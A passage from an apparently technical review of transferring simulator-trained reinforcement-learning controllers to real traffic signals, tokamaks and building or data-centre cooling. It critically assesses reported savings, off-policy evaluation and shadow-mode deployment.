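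For the first three kinds of mismatch, the loss is the average travel time in SUMO minus the average in CityFlow. Policies with no remedy lost performance under all four kinds. Delayed actions caused the highest median loss of any group of settings, and restricted phase changes caused some of the smallest losses.

The loss from delay was also the most recoverable. Delayed-Q and PRLight, which act on a predicted state, removed most of it, although both assumed a delay of 20 seconds and the true delay was up to 60. A third method trained under the delay but acted on the current state, and it recovered little, so the recovery came from prediction and not from experience of the delay alone.

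Remedies for restricted phase changes also worked reliably. The best was domain randomization over random rule tables, combined with a *shield* that replaces any forbidden request with the best permitted one. Using a shield doesn't require estimating the mismatch, because the engineers already know the signal's rules.

### Remedies that helped one junction and harmed another

Results were less consistent with faulty sensors. The table shows the median loss for DQN, in seconds of average travel time, over ten networks and four levels of severity. Reconstruction uses a neural network to estimate the true readings from the corrupted ones before the policy receives its input.

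| Sensor fault | No remedy | Domain randomization | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy counts | 102 | 60 | 30 |
| Short detection range | 322 | 103 | 54 |
| Failed detectors | 69 | 265 | 138 |
| All three together | 252 | 65 | 74 |

Reconstruction beat domain randomization on each single fault. It also did better overall than four methods that compress the readings into a form meant to be unaffected by corruption. But when detectors failed, both remedies in the table were worse than doing nothing. Domain randomization increased DQN's loss in 68 of the 160 combinations of network and sensor setting, and reconstruction increased it in 47.

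Domain randomization could help at one junction and hurt at another. With detectors limited to 100 metres, it cut the loss at the single junction in Bullhead City from 2,216 seconds to 21. At the single junction in Ingolstadt, it raised the loss from 6 seconds to 124. Ingolstadt's junction had the lightest traffic, and the two simulators' results differed there by only 5.8 seconds before anyone added a fault, so there was little loss to reduce.

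The figures for failed detectors are less certain. Each result without a remedy comes from a single run, in which one random draw decides which detectors fail. On four of the ten networks, the loss was identical at failure rates of 5 and 20 per cent, probably because the same detectors failed both times. The results for the remedies are averages over their five best checkpoints (versions of the policy saved during training), chosen by their performance in SUMO. The remedies did poorly here even though that choice favours them.

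A remedy can recover most of a large loss and still leave a controller that is slower than a simple fixed cycle, and so not worth installing. Al Rafi and colleagues compared DQN with a fixed cycle that gives each phase 30 seconds and reads no sensors. With all three sensor faults together, DQN without a remedy was slower than this cycle in 29 of 40 cases. With domain randomization, it was still slower in 22.

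On the transition settings, four of the five remedies recovered about the same amount, while the original grounded action transformation recovered almost nothing. UGAT uses the same two models but rejects uncertain transformations, so those transformations probably caused the original method's poor result. Domain randomization, one of the four, used no SUMO data, whereas the others each used 100 hours of it. Domain randomization would be the better choice for an operator who can't experiment for that long.

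Of the three remedies for a hidden objective, only one did better than doing nothing. It estimates the objective's weights from the scores of short trial policies, then retrains. The comparison was uneven in its favour, because only this remedy could keep the original policy if nothing scored better. With PressLight and the safety objective, it kept the original policy on at least six of the ten networks.

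Even a perfect estimate of an objective can be harmful if the objective omits something important. The safety objective penalised near-collisions and, less heavily, queues. Stationary cars rarely have near-collisions, so holding traffic back could reduce the penalty. At Cologne's single junction, a PressLight policy trained directly on this objective let through 1,001 vehicles in an hour, against 1,995 before, and the average travel time rose from 57 to 371 seconds. The researchers had already corrected a similar fault in the fairness objective, which gave good scores to gridlock because all approaches were served equally badly.

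Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that the results depend mostly on the network and setting, not on the base controller. With the best remedy for each case, the losses for DQN and PressLight were within a factor of two of each other in 76 per cent of cases. Without a remedy, the difference could be much larger. Under the mildest sensor noise, DQN lost 251 seconds and PressLight lost 7 at the single junction in Bullhead City, while on the group of three junctions in the same city, DQN lost 120 seconds and PressLight lost 2,080. So an engineer can't assume that one controller's tolerance of noise will carry over to another.

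### Noise that prepared a policy for nothing

In the EXL-50U tokamak study, Shi and colleagues trained controllers in four learned simulators and tested them in a physics solver. As a simple form of robust training, they also trained a second controller in each simulator with random noise added to its actions. The controllers trained with noise completed 5 of 24 test runs, while those trained without it completed 19, including the same 5. Training with noise shortened the average run from 373 to 208 steps out of 400.

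Training with noise also made control less accurate. In the five conditions where both kinds of controller finished, the average error in plasma current was 10.3 kiloamperes for controllers trained without noise and 25.1 kiloamperes for those trained with it.

The solver carried out commands without added noise, so training had prepared the controllers for a problem that the test did not contain. The noise may also have pushed the simulated plasma into states that the simulators predicted badly. The results only partly fit this second explanation. The simulator with the narrowest training data produced the worst noise-trained controller, which failed within 33 steps every time, but the simulator with the broadest data produced one that completed only one run in six. The results show that action noise can do serious harm, but Shi and colleagues tested a single noise setting and trained one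 controller for each combination, so we can't tell whether it usually does.

### Varied plasmas on the DIII-D tokamak

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) varied quantities that differ between real plasmas. They trained four controllers for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, in a physics-based simulator that started from states recorded in earlier discharges. For the first two controllers, each training episode began with a random temperature, a random level of impurities and slightly altered coil currents. The researchers also added noise to the simulated sensors, basing its size on measurements of the real sensors.

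The controllers replaced the machine's usual system for controlling the plasma's shape. They read the magnetic sensors directly and sent new commands to 18 coils every 250 microseconds. They reached their targets from the first discharge without further tuning. One controlled the plasma for three seconds, although no training episode had lasted longer than one second. Another had trained on weakly heated plasma and still held the shape under continuous strong heating, but with larger errors.

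The first two controllers became less accurate as the plasma's pressure rose. Their training episodes started with both hot and cold plasmas, but the simulated plasma then cooled, so the controllers trained mostly at low pressure. For the other two, Subbotin and colleagues scaled measured temperature and density profiles by a random factor of up to four and held the scaled profiles constant during each episode. These controllers kept the plasma's shape within about 1.5 centimetres of its target, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the position of the plasma's centre.

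The new kind of randomization may not be the only reason for the better result, because the later controllers also trained on more recorded plasma states: 2,230, compared with 119 and 1,898 for the earlier two. But the improvement appeared at high pressure, where the new randomization should help.

One error remained despite randomization. The controllers usually positioned the X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, to within 0.4 centimetres horizontally but were off by about 4 centimetres vertically. The vertical position depends on the current near the plasma's edge, which the training did not control. Subbotin and colleagues concluded that differences between the simulator and the machine were the main limit on precision.

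### Why the results differ

On DIII-D, the magnetic sensors gave the controllers fresh information 4,000 times a second, so a single policy trained on both hot and cold plasmas could respond differently to each. A traffic signal controller with failed detectors has much less information. A zero reading could mean an empty road or a broken detector, and a policy trained to allow for both has to compromise between them. It performs much worse as a result if the detectors were mostly working.

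The same lack of information limits estimation. A noisy vehicle count still contains most of the information about the true count, so estimation can recover it. When signals are delayed, the controller has an exact record of the actions that have yet to take effect. But when a detector fails, its count can only be inferred from neighbouring lanes. This would explain why estimation worked so well against delay and noise but made matters worse when detectors failed.

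A policy trained with several faults in every episode can also perform worse when the plant has only one. Sim2Signal's domain randomization applied noise, a short detection range and failed detectors together in every training episode. It did slightly better than reconstruction when the test combined all three, but worse when the test contained only one.

The two strategies can also be combined. Al Rafi and colleagues trained the reconstruction network on randomly corrupted readings, so the network learned to estimate through randomization. An engineer could likewise fit a simulator to a building and then randomize only the constants that the log leaves uncertain. In the room example, the log and the walls' construction together narrow the effect of heating to between 0.1 and 0.3 °C per unit, so there would be no reason to train on values outside that range.

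### What a second simulator cannot stand in for

The advantage of the test between CityFlow and SUMO is that the researchers knew exactly what had changed and could change one thing at a time. They also matched each remedy to the kind of mismatch it was designed for. A city engineer whose new controller performs badly will not know whether the cause is the detectors, the weather or the drivers, and there may be several causes at once. Only the combined sensor settings come close to this situation, and they combine faults of one kind.

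The remedies were also set up with good information about the mismatch they would face. For the transition settings, domain randomization varied acceleration, braking, and the distance and time that drivers leave between cars, which are most of the quantities that the researchers then altered in SUMO. Real drivers can differ in ways that neither simulator represents, so an engineer may have no parameter to vary that would capture the difference.

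Both simulators had the same road layout, traffic demand and signal settings, and the study covered only vehicles. Real drivers may switch routes if a new controller slows theirs, which changes the traffic the controller has to manage. Pedestrians also place demands on it. SUMO turns most would-be crashes into emergency stops, so the researchers had to count near-collisions instead. They counted only those between a car and the one in front, so they would have missed an increase in collisions between crossing cars.

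The sensor faults are better supported by evidence. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter reported no data. Failure rates of 5 and 20 per cent are therefore realistic, and at those rates the remedies often did more harm than good.

The 100 hours allowed in SUMO would be hard to match on a real road. If a city let a half-trained controller run one junction for one rush hour each weekday, 100 hours would take 20 weeks. The weather and traffic would change in that time, and the controller's mistakes would delay drivers.

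## What has been measured on real equipment, with and without a simulator?

Few learned controllers have run real equipment. In a 2020 review, *Reinforcement learning for building controls*, Wang and Hong found that only 11 per cent of studies had tested the controller in an actual building. That figure is six years old and covers only published studies, so it may miss much of what companies do privately. Some published trials used a simulator, while others deliberately avoided one.

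### Meta's fans

Meta's existing data centres mostly draw in outside air, filter it, cool or humidify it with a fine mist when necessary, and blow it down to the servers. The building management system used to choose the airflow setpoint from a few readings, such as server load, cold-aisle temperature and the pressure difference between the aisles. In 2021, Meta began a pilot in one data-centre region that gave a learned policy direct control of the setpoint. Meta had trained the policy on rollouts in its physics-based simulator. The policy set only the airflow, because separate control loops handled the temperature and humidity of the air.

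Over the next couple of years, the supply fans used 20 per cent less energy on average and the site used 4 per cent less water. The water saving was smaller because the site needs water only when the outside air is hot or dry. If fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, a 20 per cent energy saving requires only about 7 per cent less airflow. A change that small probably kept the plant close to conditions in its records, where a calibrated simulator is most reliable.

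Meta doesn't explain how it calculated the savings. One chart compares the policy's airflow with the original system's setpoint over the same week, and Meta mentions that airflow savings convert easily into fan energy. It may therefore have compared the policy's airflow with what the old rule would have set at each moment. That would control for weather and server load, but it could exaggerate the savings. The old rule responds to cold-aisle temperature and pressure, so if the policy supplies less air and the aisle warms, the old rule's setpoint will be higher than if that rule had controlled the airflow all along.

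Meta also doesn't report a margin of error, the number of buildings or any figure for the servers' own fans, which may speed up when they receive less air. It does show that temperatures stayed within specification, and it was extending the method to its other existing data centres when it published these results.

### A house in Madrid

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* describes a trial of a controller in an occupied three-storey house. Every half hour, the controller chose the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump and which underfloor heating valves to open. It had trained for 200 simulated heating seasons in a *digital twin*, a simulator built to match the house. The simulations randomly varied the weather and the occupants' settings. The controller then ran the heating in the real house for 13 days, from 24 March to 5 April 2026.

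Rooms often reached the top of their comfort range, but the study reports only violations of less than 1 °C. It attributes these to sunlight, because rooms kept warming after the controller had closed their valves. The living room and kitchen have a large glass front, and the digital twin did not reproduce the solar heat accurately. The controller may still have contributed, because a heated floor gives off warmth for hours after the valves close. A policy that accounted for afternoon sun would have stopped heating earlier in the day.

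The researchers revised the simulator after comparing it with the house, but the policy did not learn while it ran the house. Two readings that the policy had used in simulation were not available in the house, so the researchers retrained the policy without them. Outdoor humidity and sunlight differed from the simulator's weather file, and adjusting the simulated values improved control. Indoor humidity jumped when someone showered and left the bathroom door open, so the researchers added this effect to the building model.

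When the researchers analysed the policy in the digital twin, relative humidity was among the strongest influences on its decisions, along with indoor temperature, the hour and the date. Humidity should have mattered little, because the reward counted only temperature and energy, so the policy had probably learned to use it as a clue to something else, such as the weather. A clue like this can work well in a simulator but mislead a controller in a real house, where a shower also raises the humidity.

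The policy's use of the date is also a concern, because at least the last five days of the trial, and possibly all 13, were later in the year than any it had trained on. The simulated heating seasons ended on 15 March according to the description of the training, but on 31 March according to a chart of the results.

The real equipment had problems that the simulator left out. A metal cabinet weakened the Wi-Fi signal to the valve relays, and a relay that lost its connection could miss a command and not get another for half an hour. Occupants who felt no immediate change after adjusting a thermostat sometimes adjusted it again, which made it harder to separate the policy's effects from theirs.

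The researchers did not run a conventional controller in the house for comparison. They explain that switching controllers is difficult because heat stored in the floor under one controller carries over into the next one's turn. They consider the savings validated in the digital twin, but the simulated results they report compare four learning algorithms with each other, not with a conventional controller. The trial shows that a policy from a digital twin can keep a house comfortable in mild weather, but it provides no evidence that the policy saves energy.

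### An office ceiling in Switzerland

In *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024) compared a learned controller with a conventional one. They cooled a 23-square-metre office in NEST, a research building in Dübendorf, by sending cold water through the concrete ceiling. The learned controller adjusted the water valve every five minutes to keep the room between 22 and 24 °C during working hours (7 a.m. to 9 p.m., Monday to Saturday) with as little cooling as possible.

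Their simulator needed only two equations, one for the room and one for the ceiling:

$$C_i\,\dot T_i = \frac{T_o-T_i}{R_w}+\frac{T_n-T_i}{R_n}+\frac{T_s-T_i}{R_s}+\phi_i\,Q_{sol}$$

$$C_s\,\dot T_s = \frac{T_i-T_s}{R_s}-Q_{cool}+\phi_s\,Q_{sol}$$

$T_i$, $T_s$, $T_n$ and $T_o$ are the temperatures of the room, the ceiling, the neighbouring room and the outdoor air, and a dot means rate of change. Each $R$ is a resistance to heat flow and each $C$ a capacity to store heat. $Q_{cool}$ is the cooling power, $Q_{sol}$ is the solar radiation, and $\phi_i$ and $\phi_s$ set how much of it reaches the room and the ceiling.

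Silvestri and colleagues fitted the constants to two weeks of records from summer 2022. The typical error was 0.33 °C for those two weeks and 0.59 °C for a later week. A model with a third equation, for the outside wall, fitted the first two weeks better but did worse on the later week, so they used the simpler one. None of their models reproduced the sharp temperature peaks in the late afternoon, probably because the equations leave out heat from lights and appliances.

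In simulation, the learned controller used 15 per cent less energy than the best rule-based one and reduced temperature violations by 20 to 26 per cent compared with the three rule-based controllers. (A day's violations are how far the temperature was outside the range, added up over every step in working hours.) It did much worse than an idealised predictive controller. According to the abstract, it used 29 per cent more energy, but according to the main text, the predictive controller used about 29 per cent less, which would mean the learned controller used about 41 per cent more. The predictive controller had a large advantage because it knew the future weather exactly and planned with the same equations that the simulator used.

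In the real trial, the best rule-based controller ran from 24 to 29 June 2023, and a learned controller ran from 1 to 19 July. The building's operators then lowered the water temperature from 19 to 18 °C, which raised the cooling power from about 600 to 750 watts. The researchers trained a second learned controller for the rest of the trial, from 23 July to 21 August.

The headline result is a 68 per cent improvement in temperature control without extra energy use. The first learned controller did better, with 69 per cent less temperature violation and 9 per cent less cooling than the rule-based controller. The second also reduced violations but used more cooling. Its results partly reflect stronger equipment, because it had a quarter more cooling power than the rule-based controller ever had.

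The comparison with the first learned controller is cleaner, but the rule-based controller ran for only six days, one of them a Sunday, when violations did not count. The researchers also dropped days on which the connection to the building failed for 2.5 hours or more. To allow for the weather, they multiplied each day's violations and cooling by

$$\eta_d = \frac{\bar T_o}{T_{o,d}}\cdot\frac{\bar Q_{sol}}{Q_{sol,d}}$$

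where $T_{o,d}$ and $Q_{sol,d}$ are the day's average outdoor temperature and sunlight, and the bars mark averages over the trial. On a day at 25 °C, when the average is 20 °C, with 25 per cent more sun than usual, the factor is 0.64. A day of average temperature with half the usual sun counts double. Real violations don't scale this way, because there are none until the room passes 24 °C and then they can rise quickly. With at most five working days on one side of the comparison, a single unusual day could change the result considerably.

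The gains in the building also didn't match those in the simulator. The simulator predicted moderate energy savings and a moderate improvement in comfort, but in the building, energy use stayed roughly the same and the improvement in comfort was very large. The simulator was good enough to train a useful controller, but not to predict the controller's results in the building.

In a later study, *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*, Silvestri, Coraci and Brandi found that a conventional feedback controller kept the temperature within limits better than their learned controller but used 45 per cent more energy. Reporting only one of these results would have made the comparison misleading.

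### Two server rooms run from logs alone

Zhan and colleagues trained their data-centre controller without a simulator because, they argue, an accurate model of a server room is expensive to build and would still differ too much from the real room. Their logs covered 20 months in one room (about 180,000 records) and 15 months in another (about 140,000). The policy adjusted the cooling units' fans and valves every five minutes.

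The policy trains on a compressed version of the data. A network turns each state and action into short codes, $z_s$ and $z_a$. One model, $f$, predicts how the state's code will change over the next step. A second, $g$, starts from the next state's code $z_{s'}$ and predicts the same change in reverse. Training pushes the two towards

$$f(z_s, z_a) = -\,g(z_{s'}, z_a)$$

This is the time-reversal symmetry in the system. The constraint requires only that the two models' predictions be consistent at each step, which makes it harder for the network to fit chance patterns in a small log. It does not require heat to flow backwards from a cold aisle to a hot server.

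The policy $\pi$ then maximises

$$\lambda\,Q\big(z_s, z_{\pi(s)}\big) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2 - \ell_{sym}$$

averaged over the log. The first term is the estimated value of the policy's action, the second keeps that action close to the logged action $a$, and the third penalises actions for which $f$ and $g$ disagree. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first term. Agreement between the models serves as a test of whether an unfamiliar action is plausible, so the policy can move further from the log where the models are consistent. As with an ensemble of simulators, though, $f$ and $g$ could agree and both be wrong.

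During 2024, the system controlled cooling units in the two rooms for more than 2,000 hours. The operator first allowed it to run four units per room, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. Zhan and colleagues measured the energy used by a room's cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by its servers.

| Units under learned control | Room A (%) | Room B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, 5 and 6 May | 4.42 and 4.32 | 6.03 and 6.04 |
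| Four, 7 to 9 May | 3.62 to 3.68 | 5.16 to 5.19 |
| Six, 23 to 29 September | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| All, late October or November | 3.40 | 4.85 |

These figures correspond to savings of 14 to 21 per cent, and no cold aisle exceeded its temperature limit. The May comparisons are well matched for time of day and server load. The largest saving is less certain, because it comes from comparing 24 hours in November with seven and a half hours on 6 May. Two other tests support it. In room B, the learned policy ran four units for 14 days in June, and the original controllers ran them for the next 14. The policy used less energy at every level of server load. In autumn, energy use also fell when the policy took over all the units in each room while the server load was steady.

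The percentages cover only a small part of the cooling system, the units that blow air through the rooms. They exclude the chillers and cooling towers that supply the cold water, though Zhan and colleagues describe the percentages as savings in the data centre's cooling. In room B, the policy saved about 7 kilowatts, compared with a server load of 620 kilowatts. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which could shift work to the chillers. The water temperature and the speed of the chilled-water pumps didn't change noticeably, but Zhan and colleagues don't report the chillers' power.

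Training on logs alone doesn't make a policy safe. The researchers compared seven controllers in a small test room they built with 22 servers. The tests ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter temperature limit. CQL, the standard log-only method from the H2O tests, saved energy but let the cold aisle exceed the limit. The researchers' own policy kept it within the limit throughout. Removing that policy's symmetry constraint made it less efficient.

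### Learning from the building itself

A third approach is to collect new data from the building. In an early example, Google's 2018 cooling system made cautious random changes for three hours. Those changes may have provided information that 20 months of ordinary operation would not contain.

Gokhale, Tiben and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Implementation of Reinforcement Learning Based Energy Coordination*, used a simulator-free method to control the heating in eight flats for four weeks in February 2023, as a service to the electricity grid. Normally each flat's heating turned on below the occupants' chosen temperature and off above it. When called on to support the grid, the system had to make the flats' combined power follow a target while keeping every room within 1 °C of its setting.

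The learned part ranked the flats by how much extra energy each would use over the day if the system overrode its thermostat now. Each flat had its own network to estimate this, retrained daily on the last 30 days of records, about 2,800 samples. An ordinary feedback controller then switched the flats on or off in that order, once a minute. On ten days, the researchers set two 40-minute targets for total power. Total power followed the shape of the target but fell short, especially at the second peak. The researchers attribute the shortfall mainly to having only eight flats.

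The pilot doesn't show how much the learning contributed. Gokhale and colleagues examined the rankings for two flats and found them sensible, but did not run the flats in random order for comparison. The networks also did not receive the occupants' temperature settings, which could cause hidden confounding. A high setting makes the heating turn on now and use more energy later, so a network without this input may wrongly attribute the later energy use to turning the heating on.

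In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe a controller for chilled-water valves that learns on a small computer inside a hotel. They started with a simulator that predicted each cooling unit's behavior by finding the seven most similar moments in the log and using what had happened next. For some units, the simulator reproduced the old controller's habits instead of physics, because valves had usually been open when rooms were hot. On 26 of 45 units, the simulated energy use fell as the valve opened. Policies trained in this simulator moved away from the recorded data, and every remedy that worked pulled them back to it. Ali and colleagues concluded that a simulator's predictions are reliable only near the recorded data, where a simulator has no purpose.

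That is a good argument against a simulator built only from the log, because such a simulator contains no information that the log lacks. It does not apply to a simulator like Meta's, which uses physics to predict what happens in unfamiliar conditions.

The second version no longer uses a simulator and instead learns every night at 2 a.m. from the building's recorded steps. It begins with the policy that the first version learned in a simulator, and a penalty keeps it close to that policy. The penalty grows with the square of the difference, so setting a valve 20 percentage points away from that policy's choice is penalized four times as much as setting it 10 points away.

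Neither version has moved a real valve. Since September 2026, the first has produced recommendations for 104 units, which the system records but does not carry out. Any saving is therefore still unknown, and the hotel's energy meter was awaiting repair when Ali and colleagues reported the trial. Nightly learning also gains little at this stage, because the new records come from the old controller and may contain few actions it had not already tried. Recorded steps show what happened after each action, but they can still mislead a model trained without the reasons for those actions, as the overheating pump showed. This limits Ali and colleagues' claim that recorded steps are the one teacher that is always right about cause and effect.

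### What each approach requires

A physics-based simulator needs engineering work instead of long records. The main risk is that it leaves out relevant physics, as happened in Madrid with sunlight and showers. A simulator with two equations was enough for the Swiss office, but the task was simple. It involved one room, one valve and two weeks of data. Nobody has shown that two equations would be enough for a server hall with 11 interacting units.

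Training on logs avoids the need to build a simulator, but it requires long records and an operator willing to run a policy that has never been tried anywhere. Zhan and colleagues reduced that risk by screening policies offline and starting with four units. Their warning that policies from simulators can hardly ever run real data centres is too strong, because Meta's simulator-trained policy controlled airflow for years. None of these trials compared simulator-trained and log-trained policies on the same equipment, so the results don't show which training method is better.

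Exploration needs the least data, but it exposes the plant to the controller's mistakes. It suits a server room where operators can limit each change and reverse it within minutes, but it would be much harder to justify in a boiler or on a power grid.

### How far to believe the savings

| Trial | Time under learned control | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About two years or more | Old airflow rule, method not explained |
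| Madrid house | 13 days | None |
| Swiss office | 49 days, some excluded | Six days of a rule-based controller |
| Two server rooms | Over 2,000 hours | Similar hours on other days, and one pair of 14-day runs |
| Eight flats | Four weeks | None |
| Hotel | None | None yet |

Most of the comparisons set one period against another, and a building's energy use can change between periods for reasons unrelated to its controller. DeepThermal's boiler trials, which lasted one to two hours each, had the same weakness. Ali and colleagues fitted a model to predict the daily energy use of a second hotel under its existing controls. Over one 43-day period under the same controls, the model's predictions were biased by almost 8 per cent, because in December 2025 the hotel used 26 per cent more energy for the same outdoor heat and humidity than a year earlier. Anyone who had installed a new controller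 between those two winters could have mistaken such a change for the controller's effect.

Even without such a shift, small savings take a long time to measure. Ali and colleagues use a formula from Guideline 14, an American standard for verifying energy savings:

$$\frac{\Delta E}{E} = \frac{1.26\,t\,CV}{F}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n'}\left(1+\frac{2}{n}\right)\frac{1}{m}}$$

The left side is the uncertainty in the saving, as a fraction of the saving. $F$ is the share of energy saved, $CV$ is the baseline model's typical daily error as a share of average use, $n$ is the number of days used to fit the model, and $m$ is the number of days under the new controller. The multiplier $t$ is about 1 for 68 per cent confidence and 2 for 95 per cent. Hot days tend to come in runs, so $n$ days of readings count as only $n'$ independent days. For the hotel, a year of readings counts as about 64 independent days.

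With the hotel's daily error of 8.6 per cent, it takes about four weeks to establish with 68 per cent confidence that a 10 per cent saving is really between 5 and 15 per cent, and about 15 weeks to establish it with 95 per cent confidence. Establishing that a 5 per cent saving is between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent takes nearly four months at 68 per cent confidence and over a year at 95 per cent. A server room depends less on the weather than a hotel does, so it should need fewer days. Alternating the two controllers daily would also help, but not in a building like the Madrid house, where heat stored under one controller carries over to the next.

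Tests of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) in one part of a larger building have a further weakness, because a room can get heating or cooling from its neighbours. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) examines this problem. One afternoon in the Swiss trial, the occupants opened a door to a room at about 22 °C, the office temperature dropped sharply, and the controller closed its valve. The office used less cooling because the neighbouring room's system had supplied it. Zhan and colleagues avoided this problem within each server room by measuring all the cooling units, including those the policy didn't control.

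Comparisons are often missing. Silvestri and colleagues mention an earlier trial that reported a 44 per cent energy saving but had no benchmark for comparing the controller with its baseline in the real building. Ali and colleagues list five earlier learned controllers and credit none with a formal verification of savings.

The published trials are also unlikely to be a fair sample of all trials. A company has little reason to describe a pilot that saved nothing, and a researcher may find it hard to publish one. Suppose that 100 teams test controllers that make no difference, that their measurements are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction, and that only teams that measure a saving above 5 per cent publish. About 31 papers would appear, with an average reported saving of 11 per cent.

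## What should be checked before and after a simulator-trained controller takes over?

A controller's high score in simulation is weak evidence of how it will perform in the real plant, even if the simulator passes basic tests, such as never predicting that cooling will warm a room. Operators can gather better evidence by scoring the controller on the plant's old records, then running it on live readings without letting it act, then giving it control within narrow limits, and continuing to check it after it takes over.

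### Reweighting the old records

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how a new policy would perform from data collected under another one. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) divides the methods into two classes. Some fit a model to the records and use it to predict the new policy's results. Others use *importance sampling*, which keeps the recorded results but changes how much each one counts. If the log consists of $n$ episodes of $T$ steps each, the basic estimate is

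$$\hat V(\pi_e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{k=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}{\pi_b(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}$$

Here $G_i$ is the total discounted reward recorded in episode $i$, and $s_{i,k}$ and $a_{i,k}$ are the state and action at its $k$-th step. The behaviour policy is $\pi_b$ and the new policy is $\pi_e$. The weight $w_i$ compares how likely the two policies were to choose the actions in episode $i$.

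Suppose the old controller chose between normal and slow fans at random every five minutes, with a 10 per cent chance of slow fans, and the new policy would choose slow fans half the time. Each slow step in the log then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each normal step gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. This weighting works well for a single step, but the temperature depends on the whole sequence of fan speeds, so the weight of an hour is the product of its 12 step weights. That product is 0.0009 for an hour with no slow steps, 459 for an hour with six, and 244 million for an hour with 12.

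A few hours can therefore dominate the estimate. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted hours that would give the same precision. If the new policy chooses slow fans with probability $p$, it is

$$n_{eff} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = n\left(\frac{p^2}{0.1}+\frac{(1-p)^2}{0.9}\right)^{-12}$$

| New policy's chance of slow fans at each step | Effective hours in a year of records |
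|---|---|
| 10% (same as the old controller) | 8,760 |
| 20% | 2,474 |
| 30% | 106 |

If a policy chooses slow fans at 50 per cent of steps, it would take about 24 years of records to get one effective hour. That policy would choose slow fans for at least seven of the 12 steps in 39 per cent of its hours, and a year under the old controller would probably contain no such hour. Longer episodes require far more data. If each episode is a day, one effective day takes about 15 trillion logged days, even for a policy that chooses slow fans at only 20 per cent of steps.

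*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) uses a low effective sample size as a warning that an estimate is risky, but a higher figure does not prove that the estimate is sound. For the 50 per cent policy, the effective sample size calculated from the weights in a typical year's log would be about 30, because the log would be missing the hours with the largest weights.

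Foobot, which works on HVAC control, found that multiplying the ratios over a whole episode can give very unstable results. It prefers a version that weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step. This reduces the variance, but later rewards in a long episode are still weighted by the product of many ratios.

### When the old controller never varied

Most buildings don't have even this much randomness, because fixed rules choose their settings. If the old controller always ran the fans at 80 per cent in a given state and the new one would run them at 76, the new policy would never have produced the logged actions. Every weight is then zero, and so is the estimate. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that such an estimate has no variance because it ignores all the data. If the reward is minus the energy bill, an estimate of zero also gives the new controller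 the best possible score.

More records of the same kind would not help. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) avoids a similar problem in ranking systems by using the natural randomness of users' clicks, but a cooling plant has no obvious equivalent. Combining importance sampling with a fitted model, as the 2015 paper does, can reduce the variance, but the estimate still uses importance weights and therefore still requires a behaviour policy with some randomness.

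The small random nudges that help engineers fit a simulator can also supply this randomness, and they could help with training. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (2024) found that logs with some randomness in the expert's decisions were better for training controllers. When the control system chooses an action, it must record that action's probability because, as Foobot warns, nobody can recover the probabilities from the actions alone.

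The log must also record which action the equipment carried out. Foobot describes a controller that decides at each step whether to switch on a building's heating or cooling before people arrive. Once the equipment is on, a rule keeps it on, whatever the policy chooses later. The policy may then choose "off" with high probability while the log shows the results of "on", which makes the weights wrong. Foobot therefore treats the switch-on time as the only decision of the day. The probability of switching on at step $u$ is the probability of choosing "off" at every earlier step, multiplied by the probability of choosing "on" at step $u$. This excludes the choices after the switch, which have no effect, but it still can't evaluate start times the old policy never tried.

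### Testing in a model fitted to the log

In *Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020) rejected importance sampling for buildings because of this lack of randomness. Instead, they fitted a linear model to the log and ran the new policies in it. The model predicted the next temperature from the last 12 temperatures, the control action and outside influences such as the weather. Their "real" building was a detailed simulation of a 600-square-metre space at Carnegie Mellon University, and the log covered January to March under a conventional controller.

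In a test of ten policies that had learned to imitate the old controller, the model's estimates were off by an average of 1.84 per cent for energy cost and 14.1 per cent for comfort cost. One likely reason for the larger comfort error is that the comfort cost uses the square of the distance from the setpoint. If a room is 0.5 °C from its setpoint and the model predicts 0.6 °C, the predicted cost is 44 per cent too high.

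The model generally overestimated costs but ranked the policies almost correctly, and an engineer using it would have picked the best one. This is useful because the policies' training error was a poor guide. It fell steadily during training, while the energy cost was lowest after 20 rounds and the comfort cost after 30.

The uncertainty estimates were less successful. Chen and colleagues refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the log and used the middle 95 per cent of the results as a confidence interval, but some of the true costs fell outside it. Resampling shows how much the fitted constants might vary, but it can't reveal that the equation has the wrong form or that the log lacks some conditions. Straight lines fitted to resampled records of the fan-cooled hall would agree closely and have the same error at low speeds.

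The test was also easy, because all ten policies behaved much like the controller that produced the log. A policy that saves a lot of energy would usually have to behave differently. Engineers should also test the policy in a model built separately from the training simulator, preferably with different assumptions.

### Running in shadow

In *shadow mode*, the new controller receives live sensor readings and calculates actions, but the system records these actions without carrying them out. The old controller continues to run the plant.

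Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025), in *LC-Opt*, include this step in a plan for liquid-cooled data centres. They built a training environment from a simulator of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The plan has four phases:

1. Engineers train the policy in the simulator and develop rules that stop it from breaking temperature or power limits.
2. They test the policy and the simulator on a small physical cooling system.
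3. The policy runs in shadow at a real data centre, and operators compare its decisions with those of the existing controls.
4. It takes supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant before any wider use.

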